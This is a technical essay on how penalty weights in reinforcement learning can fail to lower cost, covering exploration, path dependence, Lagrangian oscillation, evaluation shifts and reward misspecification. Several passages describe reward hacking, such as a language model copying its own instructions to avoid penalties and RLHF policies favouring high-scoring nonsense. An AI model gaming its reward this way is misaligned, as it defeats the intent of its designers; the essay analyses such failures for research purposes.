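The mountain car problem is a useful control because inactivity there looks like a failure to explore. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so the car must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. In *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018), the agent receives separate penalties of 1 for each time step, each backward acceleration and each forward acceleration. Nguyen trained deep Q-networks with six sets of weights on these penalties.

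In the three cases where the time penalty had zero weight, the agent learned never to use the engine. This policy is optimal because all the rewards are zero or negative and an idle car scores zero, so more exploration could not have found a better one. When only backward acceleration is penalized, always driving forward also scores zero, so the choice between the two policies is arbitrary.

Nguyen describes the problem as a time weight "set too low", and inactivity can remain optimal at small positive weights. Suppose the car can escape in 50 steps, 30 of them with the engine on, while an idle car uses all 100 steps of the episode. If the time weight is w and the two acceleration penalties share the remaining weight equally, then without discounting, escaping incurs a total penalty of 50w + 15(1 − w) and staying idle incurs 100w. Escape is better only when w exceeds about 0.23. Discounting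 would probably raise this threshold, because most of the time saved comes late in the episode.

### Stacked penalties in a language model

The optimal policy is harder to identify in *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025), which trained a small language model to write social-media posts about news articles. Posts earned rewards, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, for resembling successful past posts. They were penalised for copying the prompt, repeating themselves or being too similar to one another. When several penalties applied at once, the model began to copy familiar text, including its own instructions.

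Krishnan and Evans say that the model optimised for avoiding penalties instead of maximising reward. But the penalties are part of the reward, so an exact optimiser might do the same. Suppose an original post has a 60% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 40% chance of failing the checks and scoring −0.85. Its expected score is −0.04. If copied text passes the checks and scores 0.05, copying is optimal. Cutting the penalty by 70% raises the expected score of an original post to about 0.20, which makes writing one optimal. Krishnan and Evans reduced their penalties by 60% to 75% to restore the balance, but this would work for an exact optimiser as well as for an agent that had stopped exploring.

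The published figures do not settle the question. The listed penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, but Krishnan and Evans give 0.85 as the most that could apply at once. Elsewhere they say the reduction lowered the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. They also do not compare the average scores of copied and original posts.

An earlier collapse in the same project looks more like a failure to explore. The model wrote eight posts at a time, and training compared each post's reward with the group average. After about 100 steps all eight posts were identical, so their rewards were equal and the comparison gave no learning signal. Without that signal the model stays where it is, whether or not better posts exist. Krishnan and Evans call this reward hacking, on the grounds that the model found it safe to produce no gradient, but a zero gradient does not itself increase the reward. In the two sample batches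 they report, the average reward was 0.36 both before the posts began to converge and while they were converging, so there is little sign that uniformity raised it.

### Penalties that speed up learning

A penalty can also help an agent learn, because it provides information before the agent has ever succeeded. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee et al., 2023) analyses this effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In one version, a network makes 13 binary decisions per episode and earns a reward only if all 13 match a reference network's. An untrained network succeeds about once in 8,192 episodes, so without a penalty it almost never updates. Penalising failure produces an update after nearly every episode and shortens the initial period without progress.

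The network's decisions do not affect what it observes next, so the model separates the penalty's effect on the learning signal from its effect on the data. The penalty also does not change the best policy. If success gives a reward of r₁ and failure gives a reward of −r₂, the expected reward is (r₁ + r₂) times the probability of success, minus r₂, which is highest when success is most likely.

Even so, training usually ends at a much poorer policy when the penalty is above a critical value, and learning becomes very slow just below that value. A larger penalty on failure therefore leads to more failures, which is a reversal in the theorem's sense.

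This probably happens because the penalty counts against every decision in a failed episode, including the correct ones. A network that gets each decision right 90% of the time still fails about three episodes in four. The average failed episode contains fewer than two mistakes, so the update discourages about 11 correct decisions to correct those mistakes. Patel and colleagues also trained agents on video games, but the main game experiment did not include a penalty, so the evidence for this reversal comes from their equations and simulations of the simple model.

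A penalty for each time step can have a similar benefit. An untrained network usually values all actions at close to zero. With a step penalty, every action the agent tries turns out worse than that, so untried actions look better. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether returning an agent to its starting point at random times helps it explore. It found that in mountain car with a step penalty, agents learned at much the same speed at most reset rates, because the penalty gave them a signal at every step and exploration no longer limited how fast they learned.

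### Penalties on repetition

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, used a penalty to widen exploration. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. The agent was penalized whenever it received an observation it had already seen in that episode. Every impossible action produces the same message, "Nothing happens", so the agent is penalized for each impossible action after the first. In MysteryPath, the first mistake is penalized too.

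The experiment compared a run without the penalty to one with a penalty equal to 1/40 of the reward for success. Both used the same random seed and training games.

| After 100 training steps | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states visited during training | 84,900 | 116,000 |
| Repeated observations in tests | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Success in tests | 39.1% | 57.8% |

The test results are for familiar scenes, and results for new scenes were similar. The penalised agent explored more widely before its performance improved. At step 50, it had already visited about 30% more states than the other agent, but their success rates in training were almost equal, at about 21%. This order supports the view that broader experience caused the later gain.

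The penalised agent had a higher task return and a lower cost, so by the earlier argument the agent without the penalty was suboptimal on its own objective. Better exploration can therefore exaggerate the predicted fall in cost, and worse exploration can reverse it. In the two-route example, if the higher penalty had raised the discovery rate from 30% to 80%, mean cost would have fallen from 3.5 to 1.0 even though the exact optimum had not changed.

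The benefit depended on the size of the penalty. Dupty and colleagues report that a weight of 1/100 performed about as well as no penalty and that 1/10 destabilised training. The main comparison had only one run in each arm, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Penalties on length

Developers also penalise long answers to make language models reason more briefly. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) reports that larger length penalties consistently shortened the reasoning on the training problems, with a slight loss of accuracy. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) penalised redundant text instead. Doubling the weight of this penalty from 0.3 to 0.6 shortened the reasoning and made the policy's entropy fall faster, which suggests that the model was trying fewer alternatives.

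The penalty may not be the only cause of such a fall. *DLER* (2025) trained models with a limit on answer length and also reported entropy collapse, but traced much of it to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change the policy. Clipping often blocked updates to unlikely words that begin a new line of reasoning. Loosening the clipping limit prevented the collapse with the length penalty still in place.

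Entropy is an imperfect measure of exploration. The MysteryPath agents that gave up still had high entropy because they moved at random among the squares they knew to be safe. Counting the distinct states an agent visits, as Dupty and colleagues did, would have shown how little these agents explored.

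## Why does training history matter?

A penalty that discourages exploration does most of its harm early in training. When a small penalty for falling applied from the start, the MysteryPath agents gave up on reaching the goal, but an agent that had already learned to reach it might have kept doing so under the same penalty. The final policy can therefore depend on the starting network, the early data, the order in which penalty weights are applied and the stopping time, as well as the final penalty weight. This is known as path dependence.

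The best attainable objective at a given λ does not depend on training history. If two training histories end at the same λ with objectives of 50 and 44, the second policy is suboptimal by at least 6. This comparison does not use a difference between two weights, so it avoids the main weakness of the bound on reversals.

### Ramps and stopping times

Some researchers use path dependence on purpose. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises abrupt changes in a policy's actions. If a penalty strong enough to give smooth control applies from the start, it can stop the agent from choosing rewarding actions, so the method raises the penalty's coefficient linearly to its final value.

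*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a similar ramp for a simulated two-legged walker that is rewarded for moving forward and penalised for failure. When the failure penalty had a constant weight of 1, it dominated early learning. When its weight started near zero and approached 1 after a million gradient steps, the forward reward drove the agent's behaviour from early on. The two schedules end at almost the same weight, so an exact optimiser would do about equally well under both.

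Stopping training too early can reverse the predicted order of costs even when every run is converging to the right result. Suppose that after t million steps the cost is 20 + 30 × 2^(−t) at penalty λ = 1 and 10 + 40 × 2^(−t/4) at λ = 2. Both runs start at a cost of 50, and the run with the higher penalty converges more slowly but to a lower cost. After 2 million steps the costs are 27.5 and 38.3, so the higher penalty gives the higher cost. The curves cross at about 8 million steps, and after 16 million the costs are 20.0 and 12.5, in the predicted order.

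### Sweeping up and down

A researcher can test for path dependence by sweeping the weight λ in both directions. The upward sweep begins at the lowest λ, and each later run starts from the previous run's policy. The downward sweep follows the same procedure from the highest λ down. If the two sweeps give systematically different results at the same λ, the response shows hysteresis, meaning it depends on the sweep's direction.

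Suppose a robot can move fast, with a task return of 10 and a cost of 5, or slowly, with a return of 4 and a cost of 1. A clumsy policy between these two has a return of 6 and a cost of 3. Training switches to a neighbouring policy only if that improves the objective. Fast and slow tie at λ = 1.5, but the fast robot does not switch to the intermediate policy until λ exceeds 2, and the slow robot does not switch to it until λ falls below 1.

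| λ | Cost, upward sweep | Cost, downward sweep | Cost, exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither sweep contains a reversal. But if the researcher trains at λ = 2.4, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.8, in that order, the costs are 1, 1, 5 and 5. Sorted by increasing λ, the costs are 5, 1, 5 and 1, so cost rises by 4 between λ = 1.2 and λ = 1.8. The policies at those two values are each 1.2 short of the optimum, and the rise is the largest the bound allows.

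A sweep in one direction is less prone to reversals because half of the original proof still holds, provided training never leaves the agent with a lower objective than it started with. In an upward sweep, π₂ starts from π₁, so π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ at λ₂. If cost rises anyway, π₂ must also score better than π₁ at λ₁, by at least the rise in cost times λ₂ − λ₁, so the earlier run did not find the best policy for λ₁. The same reasoning applies to a downward sweep. Deep reinforcement learning sometimes makes a policy worse, however, and then this guarantee fails.

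Averaging over many repeats removes differences between random seeds but not an effect of order. Researchers need to repeat the whole sweep, because one unlucky run affects every run after it. Five sweeps over 25 weights in each direction give five independent results per direction, not 125.

The two directions also differ in how much training the agent has had. At the lowest λ, the upward sweep has completed one run and the downward sweep has completed all of them. Training separate agents at a constant λ for the same total time would show how much of the gap comes from training time alone.

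### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have run such a pair of sweeps over a reward weight with a single deep reinforcement-learning agent, although one may exist under another name.

The closest match in design is a simulation by McWhorter and Fu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis*. Each agent in a network sees how many of its four neighbours are vaccinated and decides whether to get vaccinated. It learns by Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. When the cost of vaccination rose, the agents kept vaccinating for longer than expected, and when the cost fell again, they were slow to resume. This difference between rising and falling costs disappeared when the agents chose more randomly.

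McWhorter and Fu attribute the loop partly to a lag in learning. If each cost stayed in place for longer, a loop caused by lag would shrink, but one caused by two stable outcomes would remain. The agents also affect one another's risk of infection, so the theorem for a single agent does not apply.

Other studies of several learners found hysteresis when temperature was varied. In a worked example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), two players earn rewards for matching each other's choices. Slowly raising one player's temperature and then restoring it leaves them at a different equilibrium from where they started. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) likewise concludes that the outcome depends on the whole history of the exploration parameter, not just its final value.

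*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses the training of a single policy, a language model that earns reward when its answers to a question agree with one another. This reward tends to make the model settle on one answer. A second term, with coefficient c, pulls it towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, the paper's equations predict that the model always settles on one answer if c is below 0.1 and always spreads out if c is above 0.278.

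Between these values, the final policy depends on the starting policy. At c = 0.2, a model that starts by giving one answer 20% of the time, with the rest split evenly among the other nine, ends up giving all ten equally often. If it starts at 30% instead, it ends up giving that answer about 76% of the time.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered ten-option questions. Sampling lowers the predicted upper boundary to 0.243. When they raised c slowly, a model that had settled on one answer stayed there until c reached that boundary or came within one evaluation of it, in all four seeds. The optimiser also mattered. In a test with a smaller network, AdamW's steps (AdamW is a variant of Adam) let policies escape from the spread-out state at values of c where that state should be stable in theory.

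This is good evidence that a neural network's training history can determine its behaviour at a given coefficient. But the monotone prediction assumes a fixed reward function, and here the reward for an answer rises with how often the model gives it, so the reward changes with the policy.

### Reusing networks from earlier weights

Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a series of deep Q-networks with different reward weights, using each result to help choose the next weights. A new network can start from random parameters, copy the network trained at the nearest earlier reward weights, or copy all of that network except its last layer.

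One experiment compared training from random parameters with training from a copied network, with or without its last layer reset. The task was a game in which a submarine searches for treasure and incurs a penalty for each time step. An exact algorithm gave the best attainable score at every reward weight, and the error was the largest shortfall from that score, averaged over five runs. Starting from random parameters gave the largest errors, so reuse helped overall. However, when the copied network was already optimal for the new weights, further training increased the error considerably, though less if the last layer was reset. This violates the assumption that training never makes a policy worse.

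Mossalam and colleagues suggest that resetting the last layer keeps the agent from getting stuck in a policy that was optimal for earlier weights. The error also depended on when training stopped, since it fell up to 4,000 episodes but was higher at 10,000. They did not reverse the order of the weights or report how each component's return changed, so their results show path dependence in the size of the errors but do not establish hysteresis.

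*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead starts each new network from the stored policy that scores best at the new weights. In the robot example, with both the fast and slow policies stored, a run at λ = 1.8 would start from the slow policy, which is optimal at that value, even if the most recent run had produced the fast one.

### Early data and lost plasticity

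An agent's early experience can also affect how well it learns later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained soft actor-critic agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one condition, they collected 100 data points and updated the agent on them 100,000 times before continuing training as normal. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

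In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a fresh agent with the same settings, the fresh agent improved quickly and came close to the best performance on the task. The data was therefore good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from it. This differs from the exploration failures described earlier, in which the data never contained the better outcome.

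Periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the stored experience raised the typical return of soft actor-critic from 501 to 656 across a set of simulated control tasks. The benefit varied by task, and resets made little difference where the original agent already learned reliably.

Later researchers treat this as one form of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new data from those that fit it but generalise poorly. The second problem can occur when training starts from an already trained network. Raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. A sweep that starts each run from the network trained at the previous reward weight could therefore give different results depending on whether the learning rate is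 also reset.

*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a similar loss back to earlier training on recorded data. Its remedy is to train a partly fresh network to imitate the old policy before the agent starts collecting its own experience.

The causes of plasticity loss are still in dispute. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is unknown and uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity. Plasticity loss measured this way cannot explain poor performance, because the two are the same quantity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to derive two causal mechanisms, while *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) states that the mechanisms remain unclear. The latter paper found that the spread of a PPO policy's random actions significantly affects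 how much plasticity the policy loses.

Unstable value learning can be a bigger problem than plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three control tasks. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, and methods that preserve plasticity helped in the two harder tasks. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main cause of failure was that the critic's values were learned unstably.

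*Reward Inflation* (2026) trained HalfCheetah agents for a million steps with a reward for running forwards, then switched the reward to running backwards. Agents trained with the paper's method, which reduces the number of inactive neurons, recovered faster than ordinary agents in the first 200,000 steps after the switch, but the two groups performed similarly later on. A researcher who stopped early would therefore miss that this effect of training history faded. The evidence is modest, with eight runs per group and a p-value of 0.044, and the paper does not claim that the neurons caused the difference.

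These studies measured effects on learning, but none varied the penalty coefficient λ, so it is an inference that such effects cause reversals. If every run starts fresh and loses the same amount of plasticity, cost may still fall as λ rises. A reversal becomes more likely if the plasticity loss grows with λ, for instance because large early penalties make the critic overfit. If each run in a sweep starts from the previous run's network, lost plasticity would more likely flatten the response than reverse it, because a network that can barely change keeps its old policy.

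Stored experience can also keep an old penalty weight in effect. Suppose an agent stores only the combined reward r − λc, and half of its stored experience was collected at λ = 1 and half at λ = 3. For actions equally common in both halves, the critic learns rewards that correspond to λ = 2, whatever the current value of λ. Storing r and c separately avoids this problem.

### When λ changes during training

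In constrained problems, λ changes throughout training. With cost limit d and step size η, the gradient update mentioned earlier is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The policy then trains for a while with the new λ, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the limit is 20 and an exact optimiser's cost would be 60 − 10λ, so λ = 4 meets the limit exactly. Let η = 0.1, and suppose that after each update of λ the policy's cost moves halfway to the exact optimiser's.

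| Update | λ | Actual cost | Exact optimum's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 20 | 25 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 22.5 | 25 |

The first update sets the penalty λ to the right value, but the policy has not yet adapted to it, so the cost is still 40 and λ keeps rising. λ stops rising at 6, when the cost reaches the limit. By then the penalty is too high, and the cost falls to 10. λ then drops too far, and the cost rises above the limit again.

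Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. λ rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit, about a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. They also noted that λ can drift from the right value even if it starts there, because each round only partly optimises the policy.

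Their PID method sets λ from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I × I + K_D × D)

I is the accumulated excess cost, which cannot fall below zero. D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three K values sets the strength of its term, and with K_P = K_D = 0 the method reduces to the gradient update.

The K_P term responds at once to the current excess. In the example, adding K_P = 0.05 and keeping K_I = 0.1 raises λ to 6 at the first update. The cost then falls no lower than 15.6 and stays within about 0.2 of the limit from the sixth update on. The K_D term adds a penalty when the cost is rising, even while the cost is still below the limit.

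Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym, an older collection of tasks similar to those in Safety Gymnasium. The gradient update caused oscillation or slow overshoot in most environments. Adding the K_P term damped the oscillations and reduced total violations in all four environments they studied closely, except when K_I was already large. A large K_I also suppressed oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes and lowered the task return. The advantage may not be general, since Spoor and colleagues found neither method consistently better.

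### Why the final λ is not a test

The monotone prediction compares policies that are each optimal for a constant λ, but the policies in these runs trained under a changing λ. A plot of final cost against final λ across many such runs can therefore show false reversals. In the example, λ equals 4 at updates 1 and 5, but the costs are 40 and 15. A run that stopped at update 1 would also have a higher λ and a higher cost than one that stopped at update 6. This would look like a reversal, even though the exact response to λ is monotone.

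Cost also determines λ in these runs. If λ starts at zero and its lower bound of zero never takes effect, then under the gradient update the final λ equals η times the total excess cost during training. An agent that is slow to learn to avoid hazards therefore ends with a larger λ. If it also ends with a higher cost, a plot of cost against λ will slope upwards across agents, even though the larger λ did not cause the higher cost. Testing the effect of λ requires values that the researcher chose in advance and kept constant.

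### Abrupt and state-dependent multipliers

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers an algorithm that solves for the penalty weight λ exactly while the policy stays fixed. The best λ is then zero when the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value when it is above. With a limit of 25, a change in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would switch λ from zero to its maximum. Gradient updates avoid this jump by taking small steps, but they can still oscillate because the policy and λ keep reacting to each other.

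Their alternative makes λ a continuous function of recent episodes. It adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and λ becomes positive when the sum exceeds the limit. If the two averages are 15 and 14 and the limit is 25, the sum is 29, so the penalty starts while the average cost is still below the limit.

Yu and colleagues prove that, in small problems with a table of action probabilities and an entropy bonus, the policy and λ converge to the same result from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. This rules out hysteresis in that setting. The proof does not cover neural networks, and it requires that λ and the policy respond weakly enough to each other and that updates become increasingly accurate.

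Some safety problems set a limit for every state instead of one for the whole task. A second neural network can then output a different multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes oscillations worse. The network generalises between similar states, so an excessive multiplier at a hazard also raises the penalty in safe states nearby. Once the agent learns to avoid a hazard, it also collects less data there, so the network can forget the penalty it had learned for that hazard.

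One proposed remedy adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, and trains the multiplier network towards a calculated target for each state. Because the multiplier can vary between states, there is no single λ to plot. Two agents can both have an average multiplier of 2 when one has 2 everywhere and the other has 4 near a doorway and 0 in an equally large corridor. These agents have different objectives, so a difference in their costs would not be evidence against the monotone prediction.

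## Why can the response reverse under different evaluation conditions?

Most of the reversals discussed so far came from imperfect training. A perfectly trained agent can also produce one if a researcher measures its cost under conditions that differ from those in training. The monotone prediction applies only to the quantity the agent optimised, in its training environment, and only if the agent still chooses actions as it did in training.

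Let J_c′ be a policy's cost in the test, and call J_c′ − J_c its shift, the cost that the new conditions add. If π₁ and π₂ are exactly optimal at λ₁ < λ₂, then J_c(π₂) ≤ J_c(π₁), so

J_c′(π₂) − J_c′(π₁) ≤ shift(π₂) − shift(π₁).

The test cost can therefore rise only if the new conditions add more cost to the high-penalty policy than to the low-penalty one. This bound does not depend on the difference between the weights, so the reversal can be just as large when the weights are far apart, unlike a reversal caused by a small suboptimality gap.

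### New dynamics and starting states

A hypothetical delivery robot can cross a busy yard or take a ramp with no railing. A fall from the ramp reduces its reward by 50. It falls on 2% of trips when the ramp is dry and 12% when it is wet.

| Route | Task return | Cost when dry | Cost when wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Ramp | 8 | 1 | 6 |

If the robot trains in dry conditions, the two routes tie at λ = (10 − 8)/(4 − 1) = 0.67. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 moves an exact optimiser from the yard to the ramp, and its training cost falls from 4 to 1. In a wet test, the same change of policy raises the cost from 4.5 to 6, because the ramp is safer than the yard only when it is dry. A robot trained in the wet would cross the yard at every penalty, because the ramp would have both a lower return and a higher cost.

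Changing only the starting states is less of a problem. If the agent can choose its action separately in each state, an exactly optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches in training. If it weren't, it could score more by acting differently from that state onwards. So if both policies reach a state in training, the monotone prediction also holds for episodes that start there. The prediction can fail for a state that one of the policies never reaches, because that policy's actions there had no effect on its training score.

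The prediction can also fail if the agent cannot tell the starting states apart. Suppose one policy costs 5 from start X and 1 from start Y, while a second costs 2 from X and 10 from Y. If 90% of training episodes start at X, the average costs are 4.6 and 2.8, so a higher penalty favours the second policy. If half the test episodes start at Y, the averages are 3 and 6, so switching to the second policy doubles the average cost.

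Evidence from language models suggests that the same training can help in one setting and hurt in another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a study by Chu and colleagues in which models followed instructions through city streets. The models used compass directions in training but had to use left and right in the test. Fine-tuning on example answers improved performance with compass directions but cut test accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The study did not vary a reward weight, so it shows only that results in training and in a changed test can move in opposite directions.

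### Taking the most likely action

An agent that trains with an entropy bonus samples its actions at random, but researchers often have it take the most likely action when they test it. For a single decision, this switch cannot cause a reversal, because the most likely action is the one with the highest r − λc, which an exact optimiser without the bonus would also choose.

The response can reverse when an agent makes two decisions in a row. Suppose an agent first chooses between a corridor and a room, with α = 1 and no discounting. The corridor gives a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The room offers one careful action, with reward 1 and cost 0, and ten sloppy actions, each with reward 0 and cost 4.

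| λ | Expected cost with sampled actions | Most likely choices | Cost of those choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36 | Room, careful action | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | Corridor | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | Room, careful action | 0 |

The policy is exactly optimal at all three penalties, and its cost falls as predicted when it samples actions. But if it always takes the most likely action, the cost rises from 0 to 1 and then falls again.

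This happens because the agent makes its first choice as if its second will be random. With an entropy bonus, the value of entering the room is the logarithm of the sum of exp(r − λc) over its eleven actions. This value is 2.54 at λ = 0, and the corridor's is 2. At λ = 0.5, the sloppy actions are less valuable, so the room's value falls to 1.40, while the corridor's falls only to 1.5. The agent then avoids the room because of the sloppy actions, even though it would never take one in the test.

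The same switch can make an agent exceed a cost limit. In the example with policies A, B and C, the best way to meet a limit of 6 is to choose A 60% of the time and B the rest. An agent that always makes the likelier choice would pick A and incur a cost of 8.

### Episode totals in place of discounted returns

An early example showed that an agent can lower its discounted cost by delaying a larger cost. Differences in episode length can also reverse the order. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot can run or walk. Running earns 3 and incurs a cost of 1 per step, but the robot falls after 100 steps and the episode ends. Walking earns 1.8 and incurs a cost of 0.5 per step for the full 1,000 steps.

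| Gait | J_r | J_c | Total cost per episode | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 190 | 63 | 100 | 1 |
| Walking | 180 | 50 | 500 | 0.5 |

Walking becomes optimal when λ exceeds about 0.76. As λ passes that value, the discounted cost and the cost per step both fall, but the total cost per episode rises fivefold because the robot stays upright longer. A researcher who plotted only episode totals would see a large reversal even though the robot had become safer by the other two measures.

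### Weights outside the training set

A preference-conditioned policy usually trains on randomly drawn preference weights, and its training objective averages over them. A weight that is never drawn doesn't affect the average, so even a policy that maximizes the average exactly may behave arbitrarily at that weight. If a weight is rarely drawn, a network with limited capacity can perform badly at it while barely lowering the average.

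For example, suppose an agent chooses a speed v, with task return 2v − v² and a cost v² weighted by λ. The best speed is 1/(1 + λ). The agent trains only at λ = 0, 1 and 2, and its network can represent only speeds that are quadratic functions of λ. One quadratic gives the best speed at all three training weights, so training reaches an exact optimum.

| λ | Best speed | Learned speed | Cost at learned speed |
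|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The curve turns upwards beyond the training range, and at λ = 4 the agent moves as fast as it did with no penalty. Neural networks do not extrapolate in exactly this way, but a good fit at the training weights does not determine their behaviour at other weights. The same problem could also have contributed to poor controllability in agents like those De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, if some of the test weights were rare in training.

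*Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) compares ways to estimate policies for reward weights between those used in training. Its main task simulates cancer treatment, with a penalty for losing natural killer cells, a type of immune cell. Amad and van der Schaar trained PPO agents at penalty coefficients of 0, 5 and 10 and took 1,000 state-action pairs from each. They fitted eight kinds of model to this data and tested them at the eight whole-number coefficients in between.

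Average reward across the eight methods ranged from −38 to 102. An ordinary network that took the coefficient as an input scored lowest. The best method assumed that actions change efficiently with the coefficient and stay close to actions seen in the data. All eight methods had the same data, so the differences came from how they interpolated between the trained coefficients. With the best method, the penalty for cell loss closely tracked that of PPO agents trained separately at each coefficient. The average rewards do not show whether the weaker methods produced reversals, and these models imitated trained agents instead of learning from the reward. The test also covered only coefficients between the trained ones, where prediction is usually easier than outside that range.

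### When the reward leaves something out

In a variant of the cancer task, the penalty applied only when the change in cell count crossed a threshold. If λ multiplies this thresholded penalty, the monotone prediction holds for the penalty but not for total cell loss. An agent could respond to a higher λ by replacing one loss of 10 units with fifteen losses of 1 unit, each too small to trigger the penalty. The penalised loss would fall from 10 to 0, while the total loss would rise from 10 to 15.

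A milder mismatch arises when the reward has the right components but the wrong weights. Suppose the designer's true objective is J_r − λ*J_c but the agent trains with some other λ. For exact optima π₁ and π₂ at λ₁ < λ₂ ≤ λ*, the optimality of π₂ implies that the true objective rises by at least (λ* − λ₂)(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)), which cannot be negative. The same argument applies above λ*, so the true objective never falls as λ moves towards λ* from either side. With λ* = 1, policies A, B and C have true objectives of 2, 4 and 2, so the true objective rises and then falls as λ increases, even when training finds the exact optimum.

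There is no such guarantee when the reward uses a different measure altogether. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine misspecified rewards for four environments: traffic control, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. For each, they trained agents of different sizes and measured both the proxy reward used in training and the true reward. In five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these it fell sharply at some model size as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

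The type of error seems to matter. Four of the nine proxy rewards had the right components but weighted them wrongly, and one of these led to a fall in the true reward. The other five used a different measure or covered too small an area, and four of them led to a fall. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of the cars, while the true reward depended on commute times. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but left its passengers stuck.

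Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations, but they did not sweep a reward weight, so the sharp transitions they found are not reversals in the theorem's sense. The transitions still show how the measured quantity can move in the wrong direction when the agent optimises better. A larger network can usually represent more policies, so an exact optimiser's proxy reward cannot fall as the network grows, but its true reward can.

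A good correlation between the two rewards does not rule out a reversal. Pan and colleagues compared the rewards over 30 episodes per policy and found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where better optimisation lowered the true reward. The correlation describes behaviour the policy already shows, and further optimisation can produce behaviour that was rare or absent in those episodes.

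### Learned reward models

In RLHF, the proxy is a reward model and the true objective is the quality of the responses as people would judge it. At exact optima, lowering the KL coefficient β never lowers the reward-model score, but its effect on quality depends on how quality and score vary together. Replacing one of the two scores in the earlier variance formula with quality q gives

dE[q]/dβ = −Cov(q, score)/β².

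Lowering β slightly therefore improves quality as long as the language model's better responses tend to get higher scores, but reduces quality once the covariance between quality and score turns negative.

Suppose that 89.9% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, with a score and quality of 0, and 10% are good, with a score and quality of 1. The remaining 0.1% are impressive-sounding nonsense, with a score of 2 but a quality of −1. The exact optima are:

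| β | Expected score | Expected quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 2.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 6.86 |

At first, lowering β mainly replaces ordinary responses with good ones. The nonsense is too rare to matter until β is low enough for its higher score to outweigh its rarity. The score and the KL divergence rise each time β is lowered, as the theorem predicts, but quality rises and then collapses.

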